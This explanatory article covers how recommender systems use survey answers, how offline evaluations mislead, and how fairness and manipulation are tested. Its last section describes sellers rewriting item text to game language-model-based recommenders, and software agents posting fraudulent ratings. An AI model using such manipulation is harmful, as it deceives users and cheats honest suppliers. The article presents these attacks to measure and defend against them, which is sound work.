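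Survey answers are scarce. Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" on about 0.5% of views, and users respond less than 2% of the time, which gives fewer than one answer per 10,000 views. In ordinary training, the far more plentiful data on clicks and watch time would outweigh these answers. In *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) therefore gave the answers their own small set of parameters inside the ranking model, then used pairs of more and less satisfying videos to move the main ranking towards what users had said. They report that the system consistently improved satisfaction metrics in live tests, and Kuaishou now uses it.

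The word "satisfaction" can be misleading in such reports. *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026) describes a method for correcting biased satisfaction data and a seven-day live test of it, run partly on top of the Kuaishou model. Its "user satisfaction metrics" are retention, time in the app, watch time, videos viewed, likes, follows, forwards and comments. All of them improved, but none comes from a survey. In the crisps model, time in the app and videos viewed would also have risen if the videos had merely become harder to stop watching.

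Meta asks a random sample of users of Facebook Reels, its short-video feed, "How well does this video match your interests?", according to PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026). Meta says in *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) that predicting the answers helps it find more niche, high-quality videos and raises engagement, retention and satisfaction.

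How well survey answers predict whether users will return can depend on the question. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues) compared three questions that Meta asked users of a video feed in 18 countries. One asked whether a video was worth the user's time, another whether it matched their interests, and the third how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like it. Each question drew between about 59,000 and 76,000 answers. Without any survey answers, the researchers' model correctly predicted whether a user would come back the next day 78% of the time. Adding the answer about returning raised this to 83%, but neither of the other answers made a significant difference.

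Meta then trained a model to predict how users would answer the question about returning. The ranking raised a video's score if the predicted chance of a positive answer was above 0.76, lowered it if the chance was below 0.38, and otherwise left it unchanged. In a 14-day test, sessions per user rose by only 0.03%, but reported content fell by 1.36% and "not interested" feedback by 2.6%, which suggests people saw less of what they disliked.

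The finding about "worth your time" suggests that what is good for users may not also be good for the company. If knowing that someone found a video worthwhile doesn't help predict whether they will return tomorrow, a company that cares mainly about return visits has little reason to rank by it. The question about returning has the opposite weakness, since people can correctly predict that they will come back to something they don't find worthwhile. A longer period might give a different result. Several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, although the researchers knew of no clear public evidence for this.

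### What it costs to give those answers weight

The two invented posts from earlier show what is at stake. Suppose a survey model predicts that the user would call post A, the angry political post, worthwhile with probability 0.2, and post B, the explainer, with probability 0.7. If *w* is the weight of this prediction, Twitter's revised 2023 weights give:

- Post A: 1.375 + 0.2*w*
- Post B: 0.37 + 0.7*w*

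B overtakes A once *w* passes about 2.0. With X's weights of August 2026, which value replies less, 0.65 would be enough.

A weight of 2.0 means the company treats one worthwhile view as equal to four likes, or about 15% of a reply. If it shows B instead of A to 1,000 users like this one, it can expect 500 more worthwhile views and 150 more likes, but 80 fewer replies. Replies can bring other people back to the app to answer, so the company might also lose some visits.

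A weak survey model needs a larger weight to change the ranking. Such a model tends to predict values close to the average, so it might give A a probability of 0.4 and B a probability of 0.5. The weight would then have to exceed about 10 before B ranked first. At that weight, the model's errors about other posts would also move them far up or down the feed.

Engineers can set any weight, but they don't have the final say. Cunningham and colleagues describe how companies set goals at several levels. Companies decide whether to launch a change partly from a test of one or two weeks, which may count clicks and views. Teams also have targets for the next six to twelve months, and the whole company pursues goals such as revenue or daily users. A weight of 3 could therefore put B first and still fail its launch test because people wrote fewer replies. Users don't set the goals at any level, so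 their answers count only as much as the company decides.

A company can also put B first without surveying users. In 2021, Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to raise political posts in its ranking. If Twitter had done the same with replies in 2023, post A would have scored 0.025, from its likes alone, and B would have scored 0.37. This approach is much cheaper than running a survey, but it would also lower political posts that drew thoughtful replies.

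### Quality scores and long-term goals

Many platforms also give each item a quality score, which is the same for every viewer. The score can come from paid raters, fixed rules or a model trained on human labels. For example, YouTube predicts whether a video is sensationalist, and LinkedIn predicts whether a post shares knowledge and advice.

Quality scores tend to look worse in short tests than in long ones, and a two-week launch test would have favoured the wrong choice at both Facebook and YouTube. For a random group of users, Facebook removed some of these scores from the ranking, mainly those that detected clickbait and pages full of advertisements. These users saw about 0.4% more posts than others after a month, but were less active after two years. When YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" or tabloid-style videos, watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months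 it had risen above that of a comparison group.

Companies can also estimate a post's quality from who engages with it. In 2020, Facebook found that comments that appealed across the political spectrum tended to have much higher quality than those that appealed to only one side. Ranking by this broad appeal is called bridging. It could offset the main drawback of Milli and colleagues' stated-preference feed, because attacks on one side rarely appeal to both.

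Negative feedback is also a useful signal, although people rarely give it. In a 2022 Facebook analysis, users gave negative reactions only about 0.5% as often as positive ones. Even so, when Facebook used clicks on the "X" in the corner of a post to predict dislikes, "worth your time" ratings rose by 3.3% and viral inflammatory content fell by 8–10%.

A company could avoid defining quality by choosing the weights that bring the most people back over months or years. But each set of weights needs a large, long experiment, so a company can try only a few. Past data are more plentiful, but users who reply a lot differ from other users in many other ways, and statistical adjustments can't reliably account for those differences. Retention is also a crude measure of benefit. In the crisps model, people keep visiting as long as they gain anything at all, so a company that watches only return visits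 can't tell a feed that people value highly from one that is barely worth opening.

### Why people's answers can mislead too

The people who answer surveys may differ from those who don't. Kuaishou shows its question only after someone has watched seven seconds or half of a video, so it gets no answers from people who swipe away at once. Meta asked about skipped videos too, and adjusted its results for differences between respondents and non-respondents. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025), which describes the news research platform POPROX, explains that surveys give evidence about readers whose behaviour reveals little. These quiet users are also especially hard to reach. POPROX's users are unpaid volunteers, and its researchers are considering whether they need to reward people for answering.

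A small minority of users often produces most of the likes and replies, and groups can coordinate to inflate them. Random surveys are much harder to manipulate because the platform chooses whom to ask.

People may also give answers that flatter them. Someone might call a documentary worthwhile and a celebrity video a waste of time, then choose the celebrity video every evening. Researchers use indirect questions because people may be more honest about others than about themselves. Participants at the 2024 workshop often got different results when they asked whether a post would make people angry than when they asked whether it made the user angry. Most people also answer 4 or 5 on five-point scales, so YouTube once used a scale that ran from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding", with only one negative option.

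Cunningham and colleagues note that, because answers are sensitive to wording, a company can try different wordings until the answers to an innocent-sounding question justify a controversial decision. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. If so, Facebook used the survey to support a decision it had already made. Publishing the questions and the reasons for choosing them would let outsiders judge those choices.

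Stated interests are even less informative when people can express them only as broad categories. In *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, Park (2026) examined a news app's records from January to June 2026, covering 1,583 user profiles, 95,143 recommended articles and 17,512 clicks. For 698 users, Park could compare the categories they had selected as interests with those they clicked on. The category a user clicked most was among their stated interests 77% of the time, but the figure was still 62% when Park shuffled the stated interests between users, presumably because many people choose the same popular categories.

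Park also compared each user's stated interests with their three most-clicked categories, dividing the number of categories on both lists by the number on either. The average overlap was only 0.23, compared with 0.16 after shuffling. The score is low partly because a user who selects ten categories can't score above 0.3, even if all three of their most-clicked categories are among them. The overlap was higher, at 0.31, among people with at least ten clicks. The app kept only the latest version of each profile, so the comparison may use interests that some users changed after clicking.

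Clicks were also an imperfect measure of preference. About 65% came through headline sections. Of the clicks that Park could compare with a recommendation list from the same day, only 11% were on an article in that list, compared with 9% expected by chance. Someone may open the top story about an earthquake because of its position and the day's events, rather than a lasting interest in earthquakes.

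The app's recommendations differed from both users' stated interests and their clicks. The most common category made up 37% of recommended articles but 69% of clicks, so looking only at the recommendations would overstate the variety of what people opened. Much of the gap in variety disappeared when Park accounted for people clicking on far fewer articles than the app recommended, though clicks remained somewhat more concentrated. These figures come from one app and might differ elsewhere, but they give companies good reason to record stated interests, recommendations and clicks separately, and not to substitute one for another.

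Asking users about individual posts is more precise than asking about broad categories, because a user who ticks "politics" has not said which political posts they want. In the Twitter audit, participants were about as keen on political tweets as on tweets in general when shown the newest ones. They objected more to the political tweets that the ranking chose, and a list of interests would not have revealed this.

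### Using answers to interpret behaviour

Users' answers about what they value are scarce and their behaviour is ambiguous, so some researchers use the answers to work out which behaviour to trust. Milli and colleagues describe a 2021 method that counts passive engagement only to the extent that it agrees with, and helps to predict, what users say they want. They also describe a model by Agarwal and colleagues that uses the timing of people's return visits to a platform to estimate whether its recommendations suited their deeper preferences. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that a small amount of extra data could help a platform learn which kinds of content people consume on impulse, like crisps, and which they consume because they value it, like salad. The platform could then rely on engagement mainly for the second kind.

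A recommender could also show nothing when no item is good enough. Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, propose this for apps that suggest places to visit, where a bad suggestion can lead to a wasted journey. Their system recommends a place only if the probability that the visit will be worth the trip is above a set threshold. They tested the idea on simulated travellers. A social media company would have much less incentive to adopt it. In the crisps example, a feed that ended when the reflective self had had enough would show ten items instead of 15. The user's benefit would rise from 0 to 5, but the company would have a third fewer items to sell advertising beside.

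## Checking that accuracy figures from past logs can be believed

A company that has changed its weights or its model can start with an offline evaluation, which uses stored records of past behaviour to check whether the new ranking is better before any user sees it. This is cheap and puts no users at risk. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) explains that it can eliminate the worst models before tests with real people. Many academic researchers have no platform of their own, so the offline figure is often their main result.

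### One offline evaluation, step by step

Testers first split the records by time. *Ocean4Rec* (2026), which tests a video-on-demand recommender, builds user profiles and candidate lists from records up to 31 March 2026 and uses what users did from 1 to 27 April as the test. Testers hide the April actions from the model, have it rank items for each user, and check how high it placed the items the user chose in April. Those items count as relevant and all others as irrelevant.

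Two common measures turn the ranked list into a number. Precision at *k* is the share of the first *k* items that are relevant. NDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain) also takes account of their positions:

DCG at k = sum, over the relevant items in the first k positions, of 1 ÷ log₂(position + 1)

NDCG at k = DCG at k ÷ the DCG of the best possible list

Suppose a user watched three films in April, and the model's top five includes two of them, in first and fourth place. Precision at 5 is 2 ÷ 5 = 0.4. The DCG is 1 + 0.43 = 1.43. A perfect list would have all three films at the top and a DCG of 1 + 0.63 + 0.5 = 2.13, so NDCG at 5 is 1.43 ÷ 2.13 = 0.67. If the two films were in fourth and fifth place, precision would still be 0.4, but NDCG would drop to 0.38. Testers average the results over all users.

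### Records from the future

Leakage occurs when a model receives information that would not have existed at the time of the recommendation. It usually makes the score too high.

A common cause of leakage is the leave-one-out split, which hides each user's last action and trains the model on everything else. If Ana's last action was in March and Ben stayed active until December, the model predicts Ana's March action after learning from Ben's later actions what became popular in the summer. In *Time to Split*, Gusak, Volodkevich and colleagues (2025) examined 75 papers from three conferences between 2022 and 2024 and found that 77.3% used splits of this kind. *SplitLight* (2026), which describes a tool for detecting such problems, reports that leakage affected 89% of the test items in one shopping dataset.

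Gusak and colleagues also checked whether leave-one-out ranks models in the same order as a more realistic test, which hides everything after a fixed date and has models predict each later action in turn. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two tests rank the models identically and −1 if one ranking is the reverse of the other. Leave-one-out scored 0.71 on average, so it agreed with the realistic test on roughly 85% of pairs of models. A simpler test that also used a fixed date, but had models predict only each user's last action, scored 0.83. Leave-one-out is therefore somewhat informative, but it can easily misrank models that perform similarly.

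Splitting all records at one date comes closest to how companies use recommenders, according to *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026). But it leaves fewer users in the test, only 10–44% of them in the datasets that Gusak and colleagues used.

Future information can leak into a test even when the records are in date order. Wang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage Distorts the TGB Node Affinity Leaderboard*, audited a benchmark whose tasks include predicting how users will divide their listening among music genres. After each prediction, the test gives the model the correct answer, which it can use for later predictions. But each answer describes listening about five days after its date stamp. So when a model predicts on Tuesday how someone will listen on Sunday, it has already received the answer for Saturday.

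When Wang, Qu and colleagues withheld each answer until the day it described was over, every method that used past answers lost between 3% and 17% of its NDCG at 10. Before this correction, these methods had beaten those that used only the raw listening records, but afterwards they fell behind on the music data.

### Sampled competitors and tied scores

Ranking a whole catalogue for every user takes a lot of computing, so researchers often rank the hidden item against a small random sample instead. This makes the score too high, because the sample leaves out most of the items that would have ranked above the hidden one. *On Sampled Metrics for Item Recommendation* (Krichene and Rendle, 2020) showed that sampling can also change which recommender scores best. Its example has three recommenders, five hidden items and a catalogue of 10,000. Recall at 10 is the share of hidden items that reach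 the top ten.

| | Ranks of the five hidden items | Recall at 10, full catalogue | Recall at 10, against 99 random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 0 | 1.00 |
| B | 40, 40, 8437, 9266, 4482 | 0 | 0.40 |
| C | 212, 2, 743, 5342, 1548 | 0.20 | 0.57 |

Recommender A never ranks a hidden item in the top ten of the full catalogue, but it gets a perfect score when each hidden item is ranked against a sample of 99 others. Only about 1% of the catalogue ranks above each hidden item, so the sample contains about one higher-ranked item on average, and the hidden item comes second. Repeating the test with new samples doesn't help, because the error is in the same direction each time.

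Testers who have to sample can scale up the sampled rank to estimate the item's rank in the full catalogue. If the hidden item comes second against 99 others, the estimate is 1 + 9,999 × (2 − 1) ÷ 99 = 102, close to the true rank of 100. These estimates are noisier, and Krichene and Rendle advise avoiding sampling wherever possible. *Back to All-Entity Ranking* (2026) follows this advice by ranking every possible item when testing models of networks that change over time.

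Tied scores cause a less obvious error. Many test programs list the hidden item before its competitors and keep this order when scores are equal. A model that scores every item zero then appears to rank the hidden item first. With 31 candidates, its NDCG at 10 would be a perfect 1, while a random order would average 0.147.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tie Handling Is Part of the Evaluation Protocol*, measured this error on 30,000 test cases from Amazon's beauty and personal care section. They scored products by three yes-or-no attributes, such as whether a product was fragrance-free, so ties occurred in every case. NDCG at 10 was 0.85 when file order settled the ties and 0.17 when a rule unrelated to file order did. The second figure is barely better than chance, so almost all of the apparent accuracy came from the file order. Storing the hidden item last would make the score too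 low instead.

The order of tied candidates has little effect on models that produce finely graded scores. A related score with very few ties changed by only 0.0004. Guo and colleagues did not estimate how many published results are affected, but anyone with the test program can check whether a result is affected by shuffling the candidates and rerunning the program. Ranking the full catalogue does not fully solve the problem, since the order of the catalogue can still determine how ties are broken.

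### Weak baselines

A new model's score means little without a baseline, an existing method to compare it with. Tuning the baseline badly doesn't change the new model's score, but it exaggerates the model's lead. In *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research*, Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues (2019) re-examined neural recommenders published at leading conferences between 2015 and 2018. They could reproduce the results of twelve, and simple methods could outperform eleven of those.

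That finding is about older models, but tuning still matters. In *Keeping the Index Open* (2026), a new model reaches a recall at 20 of 0.374. It would have appeared to beat SASRec, an established model that scored about 0.35 with its published settings, but several rounds of tuning raised SASRec's score to 0.389. Luck can also affect a comparison. *Diffusion Models in Recommendation Systems* (2025) cites evidence that several diffusion-based recommenders give very different results between runs, and that some do worse than simpler baselines.

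### Records of what the old system chose to show

Even a perfectly run test depends on records that the old system helped create. That system showed people items it predicted they would like, so the records make those items look more appealing than they would be to users in general.

Researchers can measure this with KuaiRand, a public dataset from the video company Kuaishou. Kuaishou occasionally replaced one video in a user's list with a random one from a pool of 7,583. In *When Category Means Move*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared these random insertions with ordinary recommendations, using only the 12,472 users and 5,486 videos that appeared in both. On average, people watched 34% of a video when the ranking had chosen it and 13% when it was inserted at random.

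Matching the users and videos therefore doesn't remove the bias. About 27% of the gap arose because the ranking showed some videos more often than others. The other 73% arose because people watched the same videos for longer in the ordinary records. This is probably largely because the ranking matched videos to people well, but the videos' positions in the list and the times at which people watched may also have differed.

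The ordinary records were more reliable about which categories did best, with seven of their top ten also in the top ten for random insertions. Zhang and colleagues also used nine days of random insertions to measure the gap for each category, then corrected the ordinary figures for the following eight days. This cut the average error in a category's watch figure from 18.5 percentage points to 2.5. A company that regularly inserts a few random videos could make the same correction, although this result comes from only one platform and eight days of data.

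The bias also affects comparisons between models. If a new ranking starts with a video that the old system never showed a user, the logs contain no response to it, and the test counts it as a miss even if the user would have loved it. Rankings that resemble the old one therefore tend to score too high, and those that differ from it too low.

Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand (2026), in *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems*, compared ordinary offline tests with much more complete feedback. They had 51 MovieLens users rate their interest in a large set of recommended films, and ranked 97 versions of various models by how well they put films that users found very interesting in the top ten. Ordinary tests agreed only weakly with this ranking. The best test had a rank correlation (τ) of 0.29, so it ordered about 65% of pairs of models correctly,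 compared with 50% for guessing. The model that did best on the fuller feedback never ranked higher than 23rd in an ordinary test.

For short videos, they used records of 1,411 Kuaishou users who had seen almost all of 3,327 videos. Every version of the ordinary test had a negative τ, between −0.17 and −0.59, which means that models with better scores tended to be worse. A company would have done better to pick a model at random than to rely on such a test. This may be an extreme case, because the ordinary records were not in time order, so the researchers could not split them by date, and some of the models treated viewing time as a rating.

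### Weighting the records

Inverse propensity weighting is a way to correct for the old system's choices. A propensity is the probability that the old system would show a certain item on a certain visit. Testers find the visits on which it happened to show the item that the new system would have chosen, and divide each click by its propensity, so that clicks on rarely shown items count for more:

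estimated click rate = (sum of click ÷ propensity over the matching visits) ÷ number of all visits

Suppose the old system chose at random between item A, with probability 0.9, and item B, with probability 0.1. Over 1,000 visits, it showed A 900 times and got 90 clicks, and showed B 100 times and got 20 clicks. To estimate the click rate if the company always showed B, we give each click on B a weight of 1 ÷ 0.1 = 10, which gives 20 × 10 ÷ 1,000 = 20%. The estimated click rate for always showing A is 90 ÷ 0.9 ÷ 1,000 = 10%.

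In this case, the testers could have got the same answers by dividing clicks by views, because every visitor had the same chance of seeing B. The weights make a difference when the old system showed B mainly to people who were likely to click. Suppose that half the visits came from fans of B's genre, who saw B with probability 0.16, and half from other people, who saw it with probability 0.04:

| | Visits | Views of B | Clicks on B | Weight per click | Weighted clicks |
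|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fans | 500 | 80 | 18 | 6.25 | 112.5 |
| Others | 500 | 20 | 2 | 25 | 50 |

The estimate is now 162.5 ÷ 1,000, or about 16%. The simple figure of 20% was too high because four-fifths of the people who saw B were fans.

The number of visits makes these estimates look more precise than they are. The original 20% is an estimate for 1,000 visits, but it was calculated from 20 clicks in 100 views. Chance could easily have produced 15 or 25 clicks instead, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 12% to 28%. In the example with fans, one more click from someone who is not a fan would raise the estimate by 2.5 percentage points.

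Estimates are less reliable for items the old system showed more rarely. If it showed item C with probability 0.001 and C appeared once, the estimated click rate would be 100% if that visitor clicked and 0% if not. If the old system never showed C, C's propensity is zero and there are no records of it to weight. A program that just adds up the records would report a click rate of 0%, even though they contain no evidence about C.

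Zhang and colleagues tested the method in simulations of 60,000 views, where they knew every propensity exactly. When the old system rarely showed the items that mattered for the estimate, the weighted records were only as informative as about 3,200 equally weighted ones. In that case, the estimates had more than twice the error of those from a cruder method that adjusted only for how much each user tends to watch. Collecting five times as many views roughly halved the error.

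To use this method, a company has to make some of its choices at random and record the probabilities at the time. A feed that always shows the posts with the highest scores has propensities of only 0 and 1, so weighting its records can't show how a different choice of posts would have done.

### Tracing a bad result to its stage

A low score shows that something is wrong but not where. If a recommender left out an item the user would have wanted, an engineer can start by looking at the list of candidates. If the item isn't on the list, it was lost before ranking. If it is on the list but has a low rank, the problem is in the predictions or the weights. If it has a high rank but is missing from the feed, a later filter removed it.

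This check doesn't show which part of a stage is responsible, because several components often gather the candidates. In *FunnelAudit*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) built a film recommender with nine retrieval methods, each of which suggests up to 200 films. The system merges the suggestions, ranks the best 200 and shows the top ten. For one user it ranked *Mary Poppins* 15th, so the film did not appear.

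The researchers tested whether a retrieval method called SimpleX-I2I, which had not suggested *Mary Poppins*, had helped to keep the film out. The film still didn't appear when they switched off only SimpleX-I2I, or when they switched off three other methods instead. When they switched off all four, it came sixth. SimpleX-I2I had been supporting rival films that took up places among the 200 candidates, but the other methods had hidden its effect.

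FunnelAudit automates this search. It tries every combination of components and looks for the smallest set of other changes that makes a component decisive. If that set has *m* changes, the component's degree of responsibility is 1 ÷ (1 + *m*), which is ¼ for SimpleX-I2I. FunnelAudit has to rerun all the later stages for each combination, because switching off one method changes which films the ranking model compares.

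Li, Luo and colleagues applied this to 258,809 cases in which a user later chose an item, from data on films, beauty products and general online shopping. They found at most 7.45% of the responsible components by switching off one component at a time. So if an engineer switches off a component and sees no change, that component may still have played a part.

The method has limits for finding faults. In 90–98% of cases where the system had left out an item the user later chose, the item stayed out whichever components the researchers switched off. In those cases, the cause may lie in the ranking model, which FunnelAudit reruns but does not test. The number of combinations also doubles with each added component, from 512 for nine to over a million for twenty. And a component that matters only after three others are switched off may not be the best to fix. For *Mary Poppins*, it might be easier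 to find out why the ranking model preferred 14 other films.

Engineers can trace a result to a type of data in a similar way. Ding (2027), in *Do Search-Augmented Recommenders Use the Latest Search Episode?*, studied recommenders that use people's search histories. Replacing a user's searches with other real searches from similar categories changed the hidden item's rank in about 44% of cases, which shows that the model reacted to the search data. But on average, the user's own searches gave little advantage over the replacements.

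### What offline scores leave out

A large lead in an offline test can shrink when real people use the system. *Towards Effective Research-Paper Recommender Systems and User Modeling based on Mind Maps* (2017) compared recommending research papers based on the words in a user's documents with recommending them based on the citations in those documents. The word-based method looked five to fifteen times as effective offline, depending on the measure, but was only slightly better with real users.

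Better records would not close this gap completely. Parajuli and colleagues point out that even complete and unbiased data might not capture the effects of the interface, feedback loops or long-term satisfaction. Records of clicks on a list of titles don't show what people would do if the first video started by itself, what posts people would write once they learned what the new ranking rewards, or whether users would still be glad to have the app a year later. A company has to show people the new ranking to find out.

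Testers who use an accuracy score also assume that the hidden action was a good outcome, so a test that counts replies gives a model credit for predicting even irritated ones. Testers could hide survey answers instead, but they would have answers only about posts that the old system had shown.

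## Testing fairness, resistance to manipulation and privacy

An accuracy score is an average over users, so it can rise while some of them get worse recommendations. Suppose a new model raises NDCG from 0.50 to 0.55 for 90% of users and lowers it from 0.40 to 0.30 for the rest. The average rises from 0.49 to 0.525, so the new model does better in an offline test. An accuracy score also doesn't measure whether suppliers get a fair share of attention, how easily someone could manipulate the ranking, or what the recommendations reveal about people's private lives.

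### Fairness to users

At its simplest, fairness to users means that a recommender works about equally well for different groups of people. Parsarad and Wagner (2025), in *Privacy-Utility-Bias Trade-offs for Privacy-Preserving Recommender Systems*, made this comparison for four types of recommender, using film ratings by 6,038 MovieLens users and business ratings by 9,872 Yelp users. They grouped people by taste, which avoids collecting sensitive details such as gender. They called an item popular if it was in the top 20%, and called users "niche" if popular items made up less than half of their ratings, "blockbuster" if popular items made up more than 85%, and "diverse" otherwise.

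Niche users got the lowest NDCG at 10 from every type of recommender on both datasets. With one neural model, their NDCG was about 0.4 for films and 0.3 for businesses, while diverse users' reached about 0.7. In some versions, the items recommended to niche users were on average more than 3.5 times as popular as the items they had rated. All the versions in this comparison included random noise to protect privacy, but niche users' scores soon stopped improving as the researchers reduced the noise, so noise alone probably doesn't explain the gap.

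Equal accuracy across groups is not enough to show that a recommender is fair. A company can achieve it by making recommendations worse for the group that was better served, so testers should look at each group's score as well as the gap between them. A model can also score well on accuracy by repeating past patterns, even unfair ones. *A Survey on Fairness-aware Recommender Systems* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) warns that a loan recommender influenced by age, gender or race could steer older people, women and ethnic minorities towards higher interest rates. If a site has mostly shown women expensive loans, a model can get a good score by accurately predicting which of those loans they will click on.

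Some developers try to remove traits such as gender from the numbers a model uses to represent each user, then check whether another program can still guess the trait from those numbers. This check is a poor substitute for testing the recommendations. *Exploring How Fair Model Representations Relate to Fair Recommendations* (2026) found that models with the same result on it can differ in how fair their recommendations are.

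A company should choose the groups and the maximum acceptable loss before the test. If the limit is 2% of a group's NDCG, the new model in the opening example fails because the smaller group loses 25%.

### Fairness to suppliers

Suppliers compete for exposure. Jin and colleagues give the example of an online course provider where American teachers taught more than 40% of the courses, while the provider rarely recommended courses from 73 other countries. That looks unfair, but it could partly reflect what students want to study. To judge whether it is unfair, testers need to measure exposure and decide how much each supplier deserves.

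A common measure gives each position a weight:

exposure at a given rank = 1 ÷ log₂(rank + 1)

A logarithmic formula gives first place a weight of 1, second place 0.63 and tenth place 0.29. An item's exposure is its average weight over many showings, and a group's exposure is the average exposure of its items. The logarithm is a convenient assumption about attention, but the weights should reflect the share of people who look at each position. *Policy Learning for Fairness in Ranking* (2019) lists ways to measure this share, including eye-tracking and experiments that swap items.

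*Fairness in Rankings and Recommendations* (2021) points out that tiny differences in relevance can become large differences in visibility. Take two items, A with a relevance of 0.51 and B with 0.49:

| | Exposure of A | Exposure of B | A ÷ B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A always first | 1.00 | 0.63 | 1.58 |
| A first 51% of the time | 0.82 | 0.81 | 1.01 |
| A first 54% of the time | 0.83 | 0.80 | 1.04 |

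Item A is only 4% more relevant than item B, but always ranking A first gives it 58% more exposure. Ranking A first 51% of the time makes their exposure nearly equal, but making exposure proportional to relevance requires ranking A first about 54% of the time. This reduces total exposure, weighted by relevance, by only 0.4%, so users lose very little. The ranking has to vary between showings, as *Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation* (2022) explains, so nobody can judge this kind of fairness from one screenshot.

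The last two rows roughly correspond to two ideas of fairness. Equal exposure is easy to check because it requires no knowledge of merit, but it gives a useless item as much attention as an excellent one. Exposure in proportion to merit avoids this but requires an estimate of merit, which researchers usually define as relevance and estimate from clicks. If the old system ranked a new seller's products far down the list, the estimates for them may be too low, and a ranking that follows those estimates will still look fair.

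The two ideas conflict when items differ more in relevance. If A's relevance is 0.8 and B's is 0.2, equal exposure means putting each first half the time, which lowers the ranking's value to users by 12% by the same calculation. Proportional exposure would give A four times as much as B, but with two positions A can get at most 1.58 times as much. *Policy Learning for Fairness in Ranking* forbids only exposure beyond what an item's merit justifies, so it would allow a fixed order with A first. Researchers haven't settled these questions. *Fairness in Ranking* (2021) notes that some measures deliberately leave merit out, and that there is no agreed definition of exposure.

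Supplier fairness can also improve because a model has become worse at ranking. When Parsarad and Wagner added strong privacy noise during training, some models recommended a larger share of the unpopular items than of the popular ones. They attribute this to the noise making it harder for the models to tell the two groups apart. A random ranking would score perfectly on equal exposure, so testers should read fairness scores alongside accuracy scores.

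Items inserted at random, as in the Kuaishou data, would provide the most convincing evidence for a release decision. If new sellers' products do as well as established sellers' when inserted at random, but the ranking gives them less than, say, 80% of the exposure that established sellers' products get, the company should hold the release until it can explain the difference.

### Faking behaviour and rewriting text

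Some suppliers try to gain unearned exposure for their items by faking interactions from accounts that otherwise behave like real users, so that the model recommends the items to people with similar tastes. They can also use fake ratings to lower a competitor's ranking. Language models make the fake accounts more convincing. Wang, Cui and colleagues, for example, describe a system in which software agents browse like humans and give fraudulent ratings.

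The other way to manipulate a recommender is to rewrite the item's own text. This matters most for recommenders built on language models, which rely heavily on item descriptions. Sellers normally write their own listings, so they can do this without fake accounts or inside knowledge of the model. *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025) adds that such attacks need very few resources and that text written to manipulate one model often works on others.

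To measure robustness, testers give a simulated attacker a fixed budget, such as a number of fake accounts or rewritten texts, and see what it buys:

rank gain = rank before the attack − rank after it, averaged over users and target items

They can also count the share of users whose top ten, or top 50, contains the target.

Chen, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *PACT*, attacked three neural news recommenders by replacing the headlines of 300 articles in a catalogue of 42,416. They compared the articles' ranks for 50,000 combinations of users and reading histories. The strongest attack, LANCE, used a language model that had learned from the recommender's responses which kinds of headline rank higher. The model could be trained on 3,000 other articles but had only one attempt at each target article.

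PACT is also the name of their defence. During training, the recommender sees an original headline and a rewritten version, and pays a penalty if it scores them differently for the same reader. The rewrites come from 16 combinations of language models and methods, so that the recommender doesn't learn to resist just one style. The table shows how many places the targets gained under LANCE:

| | NAML | NRMS | LSTUR |
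|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 1,444 | 2,275 | 959 |
| PACT | 205 | 1,271 | 50 |
| PACT, with no LANCE examples in its training | 299 | 1,354 | 128 |
| PACT, after LANCE retrained against it | 213 | 1,249 | 47 |

The last row is the most important, because real attackers adapt. PACT still worked against retraining and beat two earlier defences on all three recommenders, but on NRMS it stopped less than half of the gain. It changed accuracy under attack only slightly, from a 0.8% drop in NDCG at 10 for NRMS to a 0.5% rise for LSTUR. One objection is that wording can reflect real preferences, since some readers like a dry headline and others a lively one. A recommender that learns to ignore style loses some of this information.

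Average rank gain is a poor guide to what users see. On the undefended NRMS, LANCE moved the average target from about 20,400th place to 18,100th, where hardly anyone would see it. After the attack, each user's top 50 contained an average of 0.32 target articles, slightly fewer than the 0.35 expected from a random order. A simpler attack, which asked a language model for more engaging headlines, gained fewer than 200 places but left 0.40 targets in the average top 50. Testers should therefore also report changes near the top of the list.

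Platforms can instead try to detect manipulated text before the recommender reads it. In *GuardAgent*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a detector that uses a language model and keeps a list of written rules. After a batch of mistakes, it compares the honest and manipulated texts it got wrong and revises the rules. They tested it on Amazon and Yelp items, and every manipulated text in the test had succeeded in promoting an item in a recommender built on a language model.

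| | Amazon: caught | Amazon: false alarms | Yelp: caught | Yelp: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GuardAgent | 88% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| Language model given similar labelled examples | 79% | 5% | 65% | 4% |
| Language model given only an instruction | 32% | 2% | 17% | 0% |
| Check for improbable wording | 2% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

GuardAgent also caught every example of a newer attack that was not in its training data. It did worst when attackers swapped individual words for similar ones, which can look like ordinary variation in wording.

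Half of the test texts were manipulated, which is far more than a platform would normally expect. If one listing in 1,000 were manipulated, a site with 100,000 listings would have 100 bad ones. At the Amazon rates, GuardAgent would catch 88 of them and wrongly flag about 3,000 honest listings. A company that automatically demoted everything it flagged would harm 34 honest listings for each dishonest one it caught. These flags are better used to choose which listings a person should check.

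Neither method protects against fake accounts. The main defence against them is to find and remove unusual behaviour. *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* describes existing defences against poisoned training data as having limited effect.

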